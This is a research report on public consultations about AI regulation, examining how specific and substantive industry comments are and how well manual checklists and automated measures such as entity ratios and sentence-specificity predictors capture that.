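# How Specific and Substantive Are Industry Comments on AI Regulation?

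## How governments consult on AI rules and who answers

In a public consultation, a government body invites anyone interested to submit written views on a rule or policy it is preparing. Governments have consulted often on artificial intelligence since about 2020, and companies have responded in large numbers. Companies usually know more about their own systems than officials do, so officials can learn from their comments if the comments are specific. A comment is specific when a reader can tell which provision, system, cost or change the writer means, and could check the point or act on it. A request to move a named deadline by six months is specific, unlike a plea not to stifle innovation.

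How specific a comment can be depends partly on what the government asked. The European Commission uses questionnaires and calls for feedback. The US standards agency NIST asks for comments on voluntary frameworks, often while they are still drafts. Other US agencies issue requests for information (RFIs), usually before any rule text exists. These all differ from notice-and-comment rulemaking, the US procedure for binding rules, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule and must consider the comments before issuing the final one.

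### The EU: a questionnaire, then a legal text

The European Commission proposes EU laws, which the European Parliament and the Council of member governments then amend and adopt. For the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, the Commission consulted first on policy options and later on a text. Its *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) set out the options and was accompanied by an online survey. The survey covered support for AI development and uptake, options for a regulatory framework, and safety and liability. Respondents chose from set answers or typed their own ideas into text boxes, and could upload a document at the end, as the questionnaire from AmCham EU (2020) shows. AmCham EU is a trade association, which represents many companies and often comments on their behalf.

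Sources differ slightly on when this consultation opened and how many contributions it received. The European Commission gives an opening date of 19 February 2020, while Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2023), in *AI Regulation in the European Union*, give 20 February and count 1,216 contributions. Wahl (2020) reports more than 1,250 in *Commission*, a news item on the Commission's first summary report. The consultation closed on 14 June 2020.

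In April 2021 the Commission published its proposal for the AI Act and asked for feedback. The feedback period ran until 6 August and drew 304 submissions, according to the legal news site JD Supra, though the law firm Cooley (2021) gave 22 June as the closing date. That is about a quarter of the White Paper's total, although only the proposal contained articles and obligations.

In 2024 the Commission again asked questions without providing a draft text, this time to prepare a code of practice for general-purpose AI models, the large models that companies adapt to many tasks. The instructions, reproduced in the response from Homo Digitalis (2024), a Greek digital rights group, asked respondents to answer targeted questions, in full or in part, and allowed them to upload one document on a set template. The Commission planned to write the first draft of the code from the answers. In 2025 it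 ran further consultations on how to apply the Act, including ones on general-purpose models in the spring, high-risk systems in the summer and transparency duties in the autumn.

### The US: voluntary frameworks and requests for information

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes voluntary frameworks and does not regulate AI companies. For its AI Risk Management Framework, it issued a request for information (RFI) in July 2021, published drafts for comment in March and August 2022, and released the first version in January 2023. A company could therefore comment several times, first on a list of questions and later on draft text. NIST has continued to use both formats. It published drafts on generative AI and the misuse of powerful models in 2024, and issued an RFI on the security of AI agents in January 2026.

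Other agencies have mostly kept to asking questions. In April 2023, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecommunications policy, asked how to hold AI systems accountable, for example through audits. Comments were due that June, according to *Public VOICE*, a running list of AI consultations from the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP). NTIA received more than 1,400. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) counted 326 comments on NTIA's February 2024 request about open-weight models, whose internal parameters anyone can download.

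The White House request on its AI Action Plan was far larger. It ran from 6 February to 15 March 2025 and drew 10,068 published responses, according to *The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025). In September 2025 the White House science office issued a request for information on existing federal rules that hold back AI. The broadest collection of US comments on AI comes from *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026). Its search of the Federal Register, the government's official gazette, returned 208 results, which were narrowed to 40 dockets (public files that each hold one proceeding and its comments) from 10 agencies. Each docket had to be strongly related to AI and to have led to some government response, such as guidance or a report, so the collection omits requests that an agency never followed up.

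### How the format limits or rewards specificity

| Consultation | Draft text | Questions | Duty to answer comments | Court review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU White Paper survey, 2020 | Policy options only | Scales, text boxes, upload | None to individual respondents | None |
| EU feedback on AI Act proposal, 2021 | Full legal text | Open | None to individual respondents; summary for Parliament and Council | None of the proposal itself |
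| NIST frameworks | None at first, then drafts | Open | None | Unlikely, since the result is voluntary |
| US RFIs | Usually none | Open, often numbered | None | Unlikely, since the result binds nobody |
| Notice-and-comment rule | Full proposed rule | Open | Yes, for significant comments | Yes |

Whether a consultation gives companies a text to comment on probably matters most to how specific their answers are. A company that reads the AI Act proposal can name an article, quote the phrase it dislikes and offer a replacement. A company that answers an RFI usually has no article to name, but it can still be specific by giving a figure, citing an existing law or making its own proposal. For example, the AI company Anthropic asked for 50 gigawatts of power for AI by 2027 in its Action Plan comment, as reported by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The 2025 request on existing rules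 is an exception among RFIs because it asked about law already in force, which gave companies plenty of text to cite. Any score that counts references to provisions will rank AI Act feedback above RFI comments for reasons that have little to do with the commenters' candour.

Closed questions fix the level of detail in advance. In the White Paper survey, a respondent could rate mandatory human oversight from 1 ("not important at all") to 5 ("very important"). The Commission could not learn from a 5 who should oversee which system, or with what power to stop it. Tallberg and colleagues chose this consultation partly because the numbers let them compare hundreds of respondents, a good reason if the aim is to measure positions. But the average score for six such requirements was 4.5, close to the maximum, so the scales separate respondents less well than one might hope. Missing answers also cut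 the study's main regressions from 505 respondents to between 404 and 419.

Respondents who gave any detail did so in the text boxes and uploaded documents. AmCham EU attached its *Supporting document to the consultation on the White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) to its survey answers, which it said let members set out a more detailed view of some key points. A researcher who analysed only the survey scores would have missed this document, the most specific part of AmCham EU's response.

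US law gives commenters an incentive to be specific. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, agencies must generally publish a proposed rule and let interested parties comment. *Public Commenting on Federal Agency Regulations* (Balla, 2011) lists the exceptions, including military and foreign affairs, an agency's internal organisation, and cases where the agency has good cause to skip the procedure. The Supreme Court said in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015) that an agency must consider and respond to significant comments. A court can strike down a rule if the agency ignored a serious objection. An agency therefore takes a greater legal risk by ignoring a comment that identifies a wrong cost estimate in a named table than by ignoring a general complaint.

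Some statutes go further. Under the Clean Air Act, a party can raise in court only objections that someone made with "reasonable specificity" during the comment period. A company that plans to sue over an air pollution rule therefore has a legal reason to make its comments specific.

The AI consultations described here carry no comparable legal risk. An RFI does not produce a binding rule, so a company normally has nothing to challenge, and a NIST framework is voluntary. The EU treaties oblige the Commission to consult broadly, but they give no contributor a right to a reply, and a legislative proposal is only a step towards a law. A company that answers vaguely loses no legal rights in any of these settings. It may still lose influence, since an official finishing a draft can do very little with a general sentiment that offers no wording to copy.

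Time and publicity also matter. Balla examined 703 US comment periods announced on twelve dates in 2010 and found that their median length was 32 days and their mean about 39. He notes that serious comments on technical proposals take considerable work, and that large organisations may need time to coordinate a response. The Action Plan request was open for 37 days, and the White Paper survey was open for nearly four months.

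Cooley and the Commission, in its 2024 instructions, both warned contributors that their answers could become public, and the Commission told them to leave out confidential information. The details that would make a company's objection most specific, such as what a test costs or how a model works internally, are often ones it would not want competitors to read. Australia allowed confidential submissions to its 2023 consultation on responsible AI, and Aaronson and Moreno report that 447 of the 510 submissions were public. So a company can have a legitimate reason to be vague in public, and it may have submitted a more detailed version privately.

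### The files as they arrive

Researchers receive comments as unstructured text. On US dockets, commenters type into a web form or attach a file, and the longer comments from organisations tend to be PDFs. Tran and colleagues started with 13,698 comments, after a freedom of information request gave them 146 that agencies had not published. They then dropped everything shorter than two pages because earlier research had found little substance in such comments. This removed 10,452 comments, about three quarters of the total, and further exclusions left 2,664.

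Individuals wrote 8,327 of the short comments. Tran and colleagues did not know the commenter type for the other 2,125. Most of those were "form comments", which seems to mean entries in the web form, with a median length of 113 words. Leaving out short comments is defensible in a study of citations but riskier in a study of specificity, because a one-sentence request to change "may" to "must" in a named paragraph is about as specific as a comment gets, and it fits in a web form. Nobody knows how many of the 2,125 came from small companies without a policy department.

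Campaign letters cause a different problem because supporters send in an organiser's template with small changes. In one pair that Tran and colleagues reproduce, an animation artist and a small business owner send almost the same letter about AI and copyright, each with a personal opening. The researchers removed exact copies within a docket and pairs whose text was more than 90 per cent similar. Otherwise, one well-written template would count hundreds of times in any average.

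Researchers also have to decide how to handle attachments. Tran and colleagues checked all 165 submissions with several files and found that the extra files were mostly duplicates or supplementary material such as articles and images, so they kept only the first file of each submission.

Tallberg and colleagues had to leave out 460 of the 1,216 White Paper contributions because they lacked information on who had sent them. They also excluded 119 from outside the EU and 132 from private citizens, which left 505. In the US data, Tran and colleagues took names and organisations from the docket records and, where those were blank, had a language model extract them from the comment itself. When they tested the model against human annotation, it performed worst on affiliation. It found about 65 per cent of the affiliations that the annotators had marked, and about 76 per cent of those it returned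 were correct. Some of that error carries over into any comparison between types of commenter.

An organisation's name may not tell readers much about it. *Towards Effective E-Participation of Citizens in the European Union* (2025) describes a search tool for feedback on the Commission's consultation portal. One of the 11 people interviewed had perhaps heard of the German AI Association but could not judge whether the other organisations on the screen were more than three people in an office.

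Publication also takes time. IAPP reported that the Action Plan request had drawn more than 8,700 comments by 18 March 2025, but that the government had not yet published any because it was reviewing them first. In the meantime, several companies and industry groups posted their own comments online, so early commentary relied on letters that their writers had chosen to make public. The full set appeared on 24 April.

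### Who answers

Individuals send most of the comments in response to open US requests. They sent 241 of the 326 comments on open model weights, 81 of them anonymously. Firms sent 30, universities and think tanks 25, non-profits 17 and trade associations 9. In the Action Plan data, Carvão and colleagues assign 16 comments to "Big Tech", 249 to "Small Tech" and 9,318 to "Civil Society".

After filtering, business is the largest group in the Tran corpus, with 709 of 2,664 comments, because the two-page rule removed so many individuals. In the EU sample of 505, which excludes private citizens by design, business makes up 40 per cent, NGOs 22 per cent and academic bodies 17 per cent. Only about a quarter of the 201 business respondents in the EU sample worked in technology. The rest included manufacturers, retailers and consultancies, many of which presumably use AI rather than build it.

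These shares are not comparable because each team defines industry differently. Tallberg and colleagues count business associations as business, while Tran and colleagues put trade associations and coalitions in a separate group. Carvão and colleagues put them under Civil Society, together with private individuals, universities and large companies outside technology, such as JPMorgan Chase and PepsiCo. A bank's comment on AI regulation would ordinarily count as an industry comment, but this dataset groups it with comments from private individuals. Its "Small Tech" category covers venture capital firms and every technology company outside a list of sixteen, so it includes large companies such as ServiceNow and Snowflake.

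Carvão and colleagues also used a language model to discard 485 responses as unserious, off-topic or too vague. That made sense for a study of opinions, but it removed some of the vaguest comments, so anyone who used the cleaned dataset to measure vagueness would underestimate it.

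## What makes an objection specific or substantive

A researcher who wants to count or exclude vague comments first has to define vagueness. A comment is vague if its wording leaves open what the writer objects to, why, or what should happen instead. Specificity and substance are easy to confuse. Specificity is how far a reader could check a comment or act on it. Substance is whether the comment gives the regulator a reason, fact or proposal that bears on the decision, regardless of how precisely it is worded.

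A comment can be specific or substantive without being both. A request to delete a comma in a named paragraph is specific, but it has almost no bearing on the decision unless the comma changes the meaning. A statement that an agency has no power to regulate AI may be the most important point in the docket even if it gives no detail.

Some people define substance more broadly. The Administrative Procedure Act invites "written data, views, or arguments", and the Center for Progressive Reform, a US advocacy group, argues that views and preferences are very often relevant to agency decisions. On that reading, "I oppose this rule" has some substance. The narrower definition suits industry comments better, since an official can usually guess that a company would prefer lighter duties. But when a company asks for stricter duties on itself, the official learns something from the preference alone.

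### Length, jargon, evidence and opposition

A long comment is not necessarily specific or substantive. In *Beyond Notice-and-Comment*, Holm and Goodwin (2025) describe their earlier work on five energy and environmental proposals, where organised interests tended to send massive comments that seemed aimed at "packing the record" for later lawsuits. Lawyers who pack a record want every possible objection on file, so they have reason to write at length even if some objections are vague or weak.

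Technical language is also a poor guide to whether an objection is specific or substantive. Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026), in *DOCKET*, collected 42.3 million comments on US federal rules and found that about 30 per cent of those they analysed were technical. Their label covers both expertise and features such as addressing particular provisions or citing statutes, so it does not distinguish expertise from specificity. They also asked several language models, none newer than GPT-5, to comment on proposed rules from 558 dockets. The models commented on 78 to 99 per cent of the provisions in a proposal, against 46 per cent for human commenters, and matched the humans much better in style than in the points they made. Yet the researchers found the models' comments less specific and less grounded in evidence. This suggests that a comment can address many provisions in the expected style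 and still be of little use to an official.

Evidence can support an objection without making it specific. A letter with forty footnotes may prove that AI systems often fail but never mention the reporting duty at issue. Counting citations also misses some kinds of evidence. Tran and colleagues, who counted citations, acknowledge that commenters also use personal narrative and moral reasoning. A company that reports how long its engineers took to fix a fault cites no source, but it may be giving the regulator information that nobody else has.

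Strength of opposition is also separate from specificity and substance. For *Who Gets Heeded?* (Fan and Yao, 2026), GPT-5 labelled about 70,000 comments on 36 rulemakings by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). It classified 59.5 per cent as explicitly opposed and 36.3 per cent as requesting a change. If those labels are right, at least 23 per cent of the comments opposed something without requesting a change. Fan and Yao did not validate these particular labels, and most of the commenters were probably individuals, so the figure is only a rough guide to how often this happens.

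### Six elements

The following checklist sets out what a reader would need in order to check an objection or act on it. It was written for this report, not taken from a published study, and nobody has tested whether two coders would apply it the same way.

1. The provision: which article, section, definition or deadline does the writer object to?
2. The system or activity affected: which product, use or piece of work would the provision touch?
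3. How the harm arises: by what steps would the provision cause the problem?
4. The size of the harm: how much money or time, or how many firms or users?
5. The support offered: what data, experience, example or legal source backs the claim?
6. The replacement wanted: what wording, number, exemption or deletion does the writer ask for?

A coder marks each element "yes", "partly" or "no". "Partly" means a reader can tell roughly what the writer has in mind but would have to ask for details before checking or acting on it.

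The coder should score each objection separately, since a forty-page letter may contain one objection that a drafter can use and thirty that are no help. An average over the whole letter would hide that difference. Fan and Yao similarly break each agency rule into obligations, meaning single binding requirements such as a deadline, threshold or reporting duty, because these are what commenters contest. One comment can then be very specific about one obligation and contain nothing useful about another.

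### Three invented comments

These three comments are invented, as are the company and the rule.

A: "Overly broad reporting rules could stifle innovation and should be proportionate."

B: "Section 4(b) requires incident reports within 72 hours. We needed nine days to trace the cause of most incidents last year. Require notice within 72 hours and a full report within 30 days."

C: "Since 2019 Acme Corp. has invested $2 billion in Ohio, Texas and Virginia and supports balanced rules."

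| Element | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provision | Partly | Yes | No |
| System or activity affected | No | Partly | No |
| How the harm arises | No | Partly | No |
| Size of the harm | No | Partly | No |
| Support offered | No | Yes | No |
| Replacement wanted | Partly | Yes | No |

An official can learn from Comment A that the writer objects to the reporting rules and wants them narrower. But the comment doesn't specify which reports are too broad, whose innovation would suffer, or how, so an official who fully agreed with it would still not know what to change. The same sentence could be written about almost any rule on any technology.

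Comment B is far better, though less complete than it looks. The writer names the section, describes the company's own experience and supplies numbers that a drafter could copy, but doesn't explain how the harm arises. Presumably the company would have to file before it knew the cause, which is a problem only if section 4(b) requires the report to include the cause. The writer shows a gap of six days between the deadline and the usual investigation, but doesn't give a cost or a count of incidents, or make clear which AI systems were involved. The writer also doesn't explain why the company asks for 30 days if nine were enough for most incidents. There may be a good reason, such as a few very slow cases.

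Comment C has more concrete detail than A but contains no objection. Its figures, even if accurate, don't support one because the writer never connects the investment to any rule. An official also can't act on the word "balanced" when the comment doesn't identify what is out of balance. The comment will still tend to score highly on automated measures that count names, dates and sums.

A stricter coder might give comment A a "no" for its replacement, reasoning that everyone wants proportionate rules. Another might give comment B a "yes" for the size of the harm. Neither choice changes how the three comments rank, but such choices could add up across several hundred comments, so a study using this checklist would need written rules for when to score "partly".

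### How Cuéllar scored comments

*Rethinking Regulatory Democracy* (Cuéllar, 2005) is an early attempt to score comments in this way. It covers thousands of comments on three regulations, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center at George Washington University. Fan and Yao describe its method as a five-question checklist of a comment's sophistication. Cuéllar's 2004 draft, which examines one Treasury rule on giving law enforcement access to financial records, has four questions about substance and treats length as a separate measure:

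- Did the commenter distinguish the regulation from the statute behind it?
- Did the commenter show an understanding of what the statute requires?
- Did the commenter propose an explicit change to the proposed rule?
- Did the commenter give at least one example or discrete logical argument for the concern?

The third question matches the "replacement" element, and the fourth covers parts of "how the harm arises" and "support". Cuéllar does not ask which system a rule affects or how large the harm is. The two questions about the statute match none of the six elements. They test whether the writer understands what the agency can legally change, which is useful because an agency cannot grant a request to repeal an Act of Congress.

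Those two questions work less well for consultations on AI. A voluntary NIST framework involves no statutory requirement for a company to understand, and an RFI usually contains no proposed rule for it to distinguish from a statute. Coders would need a "not applicable" option for such comments.

Cuéllar also had a different aim, which was to learn how well commenters understood the problem in front of the agency, and he worried about people who lacked that understanding. Over 70 per cent of the comments on the Treasury rule came from individuals concerned about privacy, but the agency's explanation of its final rule did not mention privacy. Many of these comments were angry and loosely worded. One writer called the Act offensive but said that, since Congress had passed it, officials should read it as narrowly as possible. The Treasury could have followed that proposal even though it was not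 a polished legal argument, so a low sophistication score does not prove that a comment lacked substance.

Two coders scored the 172 comments, and their reliability was about 0.9 on a random sample of 34, which suggests that people can apply short questions like these fairly consistently. Cuéllar's method of combining the answers is harder to defend. He multiplied the number of questions a comment satisfied by its length in pages, counting anything shorter than a page as one page. A twelve-page comment that satisfies only one question therefore scores 12, three times as much as a one-page comment that satisfies all four. Comment B satisfies at least two of the questions, so it would score at least 2, and padding it would raise its score. Cuéllar found that plenty of comments of one or two pages appeared to have an effect, and that length predicted this less well than the combined score did.

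### Eidelman and Grom's classes of argument

Eidelman and Grom (2019), in *Argument Identification in Public Comments from eRulemaking*, set out to sort comments by the kind of argument they contain. Three specialists in regulation read about 20,000 comments and defined 16 classes. Four are generic and record explicit or likely support and explicit or likely opposition. The other 12 each name a particular complaint or request:

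| Subject | Classes |
|---|---|
| Costs and timing | Burdensome; Lacks Flexibility; Not Sufficient Time |
| Law and facts | Legal Challenge; Overreach; Disputed Information |
| Scope and wording | Too Broad; Too Narrow; Lacks Clarity |
| Fairness and requests | Conflicting Interests; Seeks Exclusion; Requests Clarification |

The grouping in the left-hand column is only for convenience. Eidelman and Grom call the 12 classes "specific" because each identifies a type of reason. Comment A would fall under Too Broad, and "overly broad" is among the word patterns their software associated most strongly with that class. Comment B would fall under Not Sufficient Time, and perhaps also under Requests Clarification, which includes demands for a modification. So a vague comment and a detailed one both end up in "specific" classes. Comment C would probably count as neutral or likely support.

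One of Eidelman and Grom's own examples shows the same gap. A commenter on a health agency's proposals supports some of them but has "serious concerns about others", which the commenter says often appear to lack justification. Eidelman and Grom list this as a substantive comment that disputes the agency's information. The commenter does give a reason, but the sentence they print doesn't identify the proposals that cause concern, so an official would have to look for them elsewhere in the letter.

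The classes are still useful alongside the six elements because they show what kind of argument a comment makes. Two comments can both score "yes" on all six elements when one argues about cost and the other about legal authority. The classes also help a researcher find the objections. Over 87 per cent of the sentences in Eidelman and Grom's collection made no argument for or against a rule, and many were greetings, pleasantries or opinions on other matters. If a researcher averaged specificity over every sentence, the result would depend heavily on how much of this material each writer included.

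### Hard cases

Suppose a company writes only "In section 4(b), change 72 hours to 30 days." This is about as specific as a request can be, but the company gives no reason for it. The request still has some substance under the definition above, because it proposes a change that bears on the agency's decision. But Eidelman and Grom argue that agencies need to know why someone objects and are unlikely to give much weight to comments without a justification. They are surely right about a contested deadline, because the official learns only that one company wants more time, which the official could have guessed. Some requests need no justification, such as a correction to a draft that refers to section 5 where it plainly means section 6.

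What counts as a substantive comment also depends on what the agency asked. The GW Regulatory Studies Center studied comments that three US agencies had gathered to find existing regulations to repeal, replace or modify. A substantial number of commenters named particular parts or sections of the Code of Federal Regulations. Even a section number alone partly answers that kind of request, but it would be a much weaker response to a proposed rule.

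An objection to an agency's legal authority could score "no" on several elements and still defeat the whole proposal if it is correct. It may apply to every provision, involve no particular system, describe no effect that anyone could measure in dollars, and offer no replacement except withdrawing the rule. Eidelman and Grom class such objections as Overreach, which covers rules outside an agency's authority or the intent of the statute.

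An objection to an entire rule can still be specific. In another of Eidelman and Grom's examples, a commenter asks the EPA to withdraw its entire plan for carbon dioxide from power plants, arguing that the plan goes far beyond section 111(d) of the Clean Air Act. A coder should accept "the whole rule" as an answer to the first element and the statute as support for the fifth, and mark the size of the harm "not applicable". If the commenter had written only that the plan was government overreach, the objection would have been vague, and the agency would have had to work out the legal argument itself.

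Whether an objection is substantive also depends on the decision it addresses. According to Holm and Goodwin, US courts generally fault agencies for ignoring technical arguments and arguments about competing interests, but much less for ignoring accounts of how a community lives. Such an account can still contain a fact relevant to the decision, even if no court would make the agency respond to it. Conversely, a challenge to legal authority would achieve little against a voluntary framework.

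A precise but false claim is the hardest to code. Suppose comment B's writer made up the nine days. The comment would be just as specific, because specificity depends on whether a reader could check a claim, not on what the check would find. It would lack real substance, but an official reading it for the first time could not know that. A coder can record only that the writer offered a fact that would bear on the decision if it were true. Someone would have to investigate whether it is true and record the result in a separate column. Eidelman and Grom left the validity of arguments to future work. They mention an earlier dataset by Park and Cardie, built from 1,000 comments on two rules, but it is for predicting whether a statement can be verified, not whether it is correct.

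Much of the value of specific claims to a regulator is that they can be checked and corrected. An inspector could check comment B by asking its writer for last year's incident log. Nobody can disprove comment A, because that would require proving that broad rules could never stifle innovation. A specific claim can therefore be useful even when it is false, so a high score for specificity should never be treated as a finding that a comment is accurate.

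### One score or six

A single score lets a researcher rank hundreds of comments or compare large firms with small ones in one regression, and a few mistakes in coding individual elements may cancel out. A total would lose little information if companies that name provisions also tend to supply figures and replacement wording. Researchers should test that on a coded sample before adding up the elements.

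With one point for "yes" and half a point for "partly", comments A, B and C get reasonable-looking scores of 1, 4.5 and 0. The bare request to change 72 hours to 30 days scores 2, for naming a provision and a replacement. The comment "Our hiring software would cost $400,000 more a year to run" would also score 2, for naming a system and the size of the harm. An official redrafting section 4(b) could use the request, and an official estimating costs could at least follow up the figure, but the equal totals wouldn't show which comment was useful for which task.

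Multiplying the elements would be worse. Both of those comments would score zero because each lacks an element, and so would an objection to legal authority if a coder marked its size "no". Unequal weights might help, but the right weights depend on the purpose. Someone drafting a rule might care most about the replacement, while a court might care most about the legal source. Any total would also depend on the format of the consultation.

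Fan and Yao's coding scheme is a better model in one respect, because it codes sophistication, stance, type of argument and style of argument separately, with 23 yes-or-no indicators in all. A study of industry comments could likewise report the share of objections that contain each of the six elements, separately for each consultation and allowing "not applicable" as an answer. If the study needs a total score, the researcher should publish the weights and check whether different weights change the ranking.

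Reporting each element separately would also be more useful to the agencies. If most companies named the provision but few quantified the harm, an agency could ask for cost figures next time and offer to keep them confidential. The missing element may also suggest a company's motive, since a company has commercial reasons to withhold its costs but few to withhold the wording it wants an agency to adopt.

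## Automated measures of specificity and their reliability

Coding six elements by hand works for a few hundred objections, but some dockets contain tens of thousands of comments. *Computationally Assisted Regulatory Participation* (Livermore, Eidelman and Grom, 2018) describes a "haystack" problem, in which the few comments an agency most needs to read are mixed in with many it could safely skim. The EPA received more than 4.3 million comments on its plan to limit greenhouse gases from power plants and posted 34,388 of them online, apparently after removing duplicates. Software can score that many comments quickly, but only on features it can count or has learned to recognise. A measure is useful only if it tracks specificity rather than something like length, and if a different tool would give roughly the same answer.

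### The ratio of named entities to words

The simplest measure comes from research on company reports. Hope, Hu and Lu (2016), in *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures*, measured how specific companies were about the risks they faced. They counted named entities, which are words or phrases that name a person, place, organisation, date, sum, percentage or duration, and divided by length:

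entity ratio = number of named entities ÷ total number of words

Standard software finds the entities, so the ratio is easy to compute and other researchers can reproduce it. Hope, Hu and Lu found that higher ratios went with lower market uncertainty, according to *Assessing Post-Reform Changes in Risk Disclosure Quality* (Aikawa and Yoshida, 2026). *Same Text, Different Numbers* (Boustanifar and Mansouri, 2026) calculated the ratio for executives' answers to analysts on 1,946 earnings calls. The average was 0.013, or about 13 specific terms per thousand words.

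The ratio ranks the three invented comments from the previous section badly, placing Comment C above Comment B. Comment A, which complains that broad reporting rules could stifle innovation, has no entities in 11 words. Comment B, which asks for a change to the 72-hour deadline in section 4(b), has five in 33 words: "72 hours" twice, "nine days", "last year" and "30 days". Comment C, which lists a company's investments and supports "balanced rules", has six in 17 words: a year, the company's name, a sum of money and three states.

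| Counting rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each entity counts once | 0/11 = 0 | 5/33 = 0.15 | 6/17 = 0.35 |
| Every word inside an entity counts | 0/11 = 0 | 10/33 = 0.30 | 8/17 = 0.47 |
| Each entity counts once, and so does a section number | 0/11 = 0 | 6/33 = 0.18 | 6/17 = 0.35 |

Comment C scores highest under every rule even though it contains no objection. Self-promotion raises the ratio because a company that talks about itself mentions its name, its sites and the money it has spent. "Section 4(b)", the detail a drafter needs most, belongs to none of the seven categories. Aikawa and Yoshida added laws and products to the list when they adapted the ratio to Japanese reports. The same change would help with comments on regulation, but not enough, as the last row of the table shows.

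The ratio also penalises explanation. Adding "We would have to file reports before we knew the cause" to comment B would improve it by explaining how the deadline causes harm, but would lower its score from 0.15 to 0.11, because those 11 words contain no entity.

Something similar may have happened in Japan, where a 2019 reform told companies to describe their risks more specifically. Aikawa and Yoshida followed 1,977 listed companies from 2015 to 2024. The average ratio, calculated using only content words such as nouns and verbs, fell from 0.055 to 0.049. But the typical risk section also became about 63 per cent longer, so companies may have named about 45 per cent more entities than before while adding proportionally even more other text. It's debatable whether that counts as a decline in specificity, because a regulator looking for facts might care more about the total number of entities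 than their density.

A researcher could exclude comments like C by calculating the ratio only over passages that contain an objection. That would probably be the biggest improvement, but a person or a program would first have to find the objections.

### Technical terms, citations and "gravitas"

Researchers studying comments on US financial rules tried to measure sophistication instead. For technical sophistication, they counted the words in each comment that also appear in a dictionary of banking and finance. For legal sophistication, they counted citations in Bluebook format, the standard US style for legal citation. They also counted tables and figures by taking the highest table or figure number in the document and ignoring implausible jumps, so tables numbered 1, 2, 3 and 99 count as three.

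Comment C wouldn't gain from the citation count, but neither would comment B, because a bare section number is not a full citation. Counting technical terms causes more problems. Long letters contain more of them, so the raw count partly measures length. Finance also has a fairly distinctive vocabulary, while many AI terms are ordinary words such as "model", "training", "agent" and "bias", so a retailer that described its staff training would get a higher score for technical knowledge of AI.

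Livermore and colleagues propose combining several such signs into a measure of "gravitas", their term for substantive weight. Their candidates include length, sophisticated vocabulary, citations, words shared with the proposed rule, and the commenter's identity. They tried this on the power plant comments and concluded that existing techniques were imperfect but already useful to agencies. They also suggest that software might look for comments that propose an alternative clearly enough for the agency to consider it. That would be closer to specificity than their other candidates, since it corresponds to the "replacement" element of the checklist.

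Gravitas makes sense for an official deciding what to read first, but it would be a poor way to compare large and small companies. It gives points for being a major company or for hiring lawyers who write at length, so major companies' comments would score as weightier because of the scoring rule, whatever the letters contained.

The largest analysis by Livermore and colleagues measured sentiment, which, like strength of opposition, is separate from specificity. It scored nearly three million comments on 1,445 rules by their positive and negative words. Agencies whose career staff held more moderate political views received slightly more positive comments, although the statistical model explained only about 2 per cent of the variation between rules.

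### Sentence-specificity predictors

Other tools learn from examples. The best documented is SpeciTeller, which Li and Nenkova released in 2015. Its training data included about 2,800 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*, half labeled "general" and half labeled "specific". The software learned which features went with each label, including the number of words, the share of numbers, capital letters and punctuation, the average word length, and how rare the words are. It gives each new sentence a score from 0 to 1.

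That number is the estimated probability that the sentence belongs in the "specific" group, which is not quite the same as how specific it is. The software could be almost certain that a sentence is a little more specific than average and give it 0.95. Ko, Durrett and Li (2019), in *Domain Agnostic Real-Valued Specificity Prediction*, built a successor to deal with this and with a second weakness, that predictors trained on news do poorly on other kinds of text. Their system learns by minimising a total penalty with three parts:

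total penalty = label errors + c₁ × inconsistency + c₂ × distance from news

The first part penalises mistakes on news sentences that people have labelled. The second part penalises differences between the scores that two copies of the model give the same sentence after random changes, such as dropped words. This needs no labels, so the model can train on tweets or reviews. The third part pulls the mean and spread of the scores towards those of human ratings for news, 0.417 and 0.227. The constants c₁ and c₂ set the relative weights of the three parts.

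On tweets, Yelp reviews and film reviews, Ko and colleagues reduced the average error by 50 to 68 per cent compared with SpeciTeller. However, the third part of their method could cause problems in a study of comments. A later version of their code applies it directly to the new kind of text, which would pull the average specificity score for AI comments towards that of news sentences, no matter how vague the comments were. Researchers could then compare comments with one another but learn little about how specific they were overall.

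On some text, counting the words in a sentence predicts its specificity nearly as well as the system by Ko and colleagues does. *Granuscore* (Ellinger, Fichtl and colleagues, 2026) reports the rank correlation between sentence length in words and human ratings of specificity, where 1 means that the two measures put the sentences in the same order and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. The correlation was 0.45 for tweets, 0.58 for film reviews, 0.67 for news and 0.68 for Yelp reviews. The published figures for the system by Ko and colleagues run from about 0.68 to 0.75, so on Yelp reviews it beats a word count by 0.07 at most. Longer sentences often do contain more detail, but lawyers also write long sentences, and any predictor that relies on length will overrate how specific those are.

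Ellinger and colleagues built a measure of granularity, meaning how broad or narrow the things named in a text are. "A skateboarder was born in the United States" scores 74.53 on their scale, where higher means broader, and "Tony Hawk was born in San Diego" scores 29.32. A measure like this might help distinguish comments about "AI systems" from comments about "résumé-screening software", though nobody seems to have tried it on regulatory comments. It would presumably also rate comment C as more specific for naming three states.

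#### The test on technical documentation

Comments on AI rules are full of section numbers, defined terms and product details, so they may resemble technical manuals more than news. In *Sentence Specificity Scores for Collaborative Technical Documentation*, D'Antonio, Townsend and Manias (2026) ran SpeciTeller and a later version of its successor on Wikipedia and three sets of software documentation. They checked whether the two predictors ranked the sentences in the same order.

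| Text | Rank correlation between the two predictors |
|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.51 |
| Python reference | 0.44 |
| GitHub documentation | 0.07 |
| Ansible documentation | −0.07 |

On two of the three technical collections, the predictors' scores are almost unrelated. Their rankings of whole collections also differ. Wikipedia scores far higher than GitHub's documentation on SpeciTeller but lower on the successor. Removing web addresses, commands and other debris did not resolve the disagreement, nor did adjusting for sentence length. Some of it may come from the version of the successor that D'Antonio and colleagues had to use, since the original trained model is no longer available and the later code did worse than the published results on tweets and reviews. Even so, a researcher scoring AI comments today would face the same problem.

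The predictors did better at comparing two versions of one sentence. D'Antonio and colleagues edited sentences to add or remove detail, and SpeciTeller's score moved in the right direction for all the GitHub sentences and most of the Ansible ones. But one edit raised a score from 0.277 to 0.595 just by adding a duplicated "such as" clause and the string "02d 23h 58m 59s".

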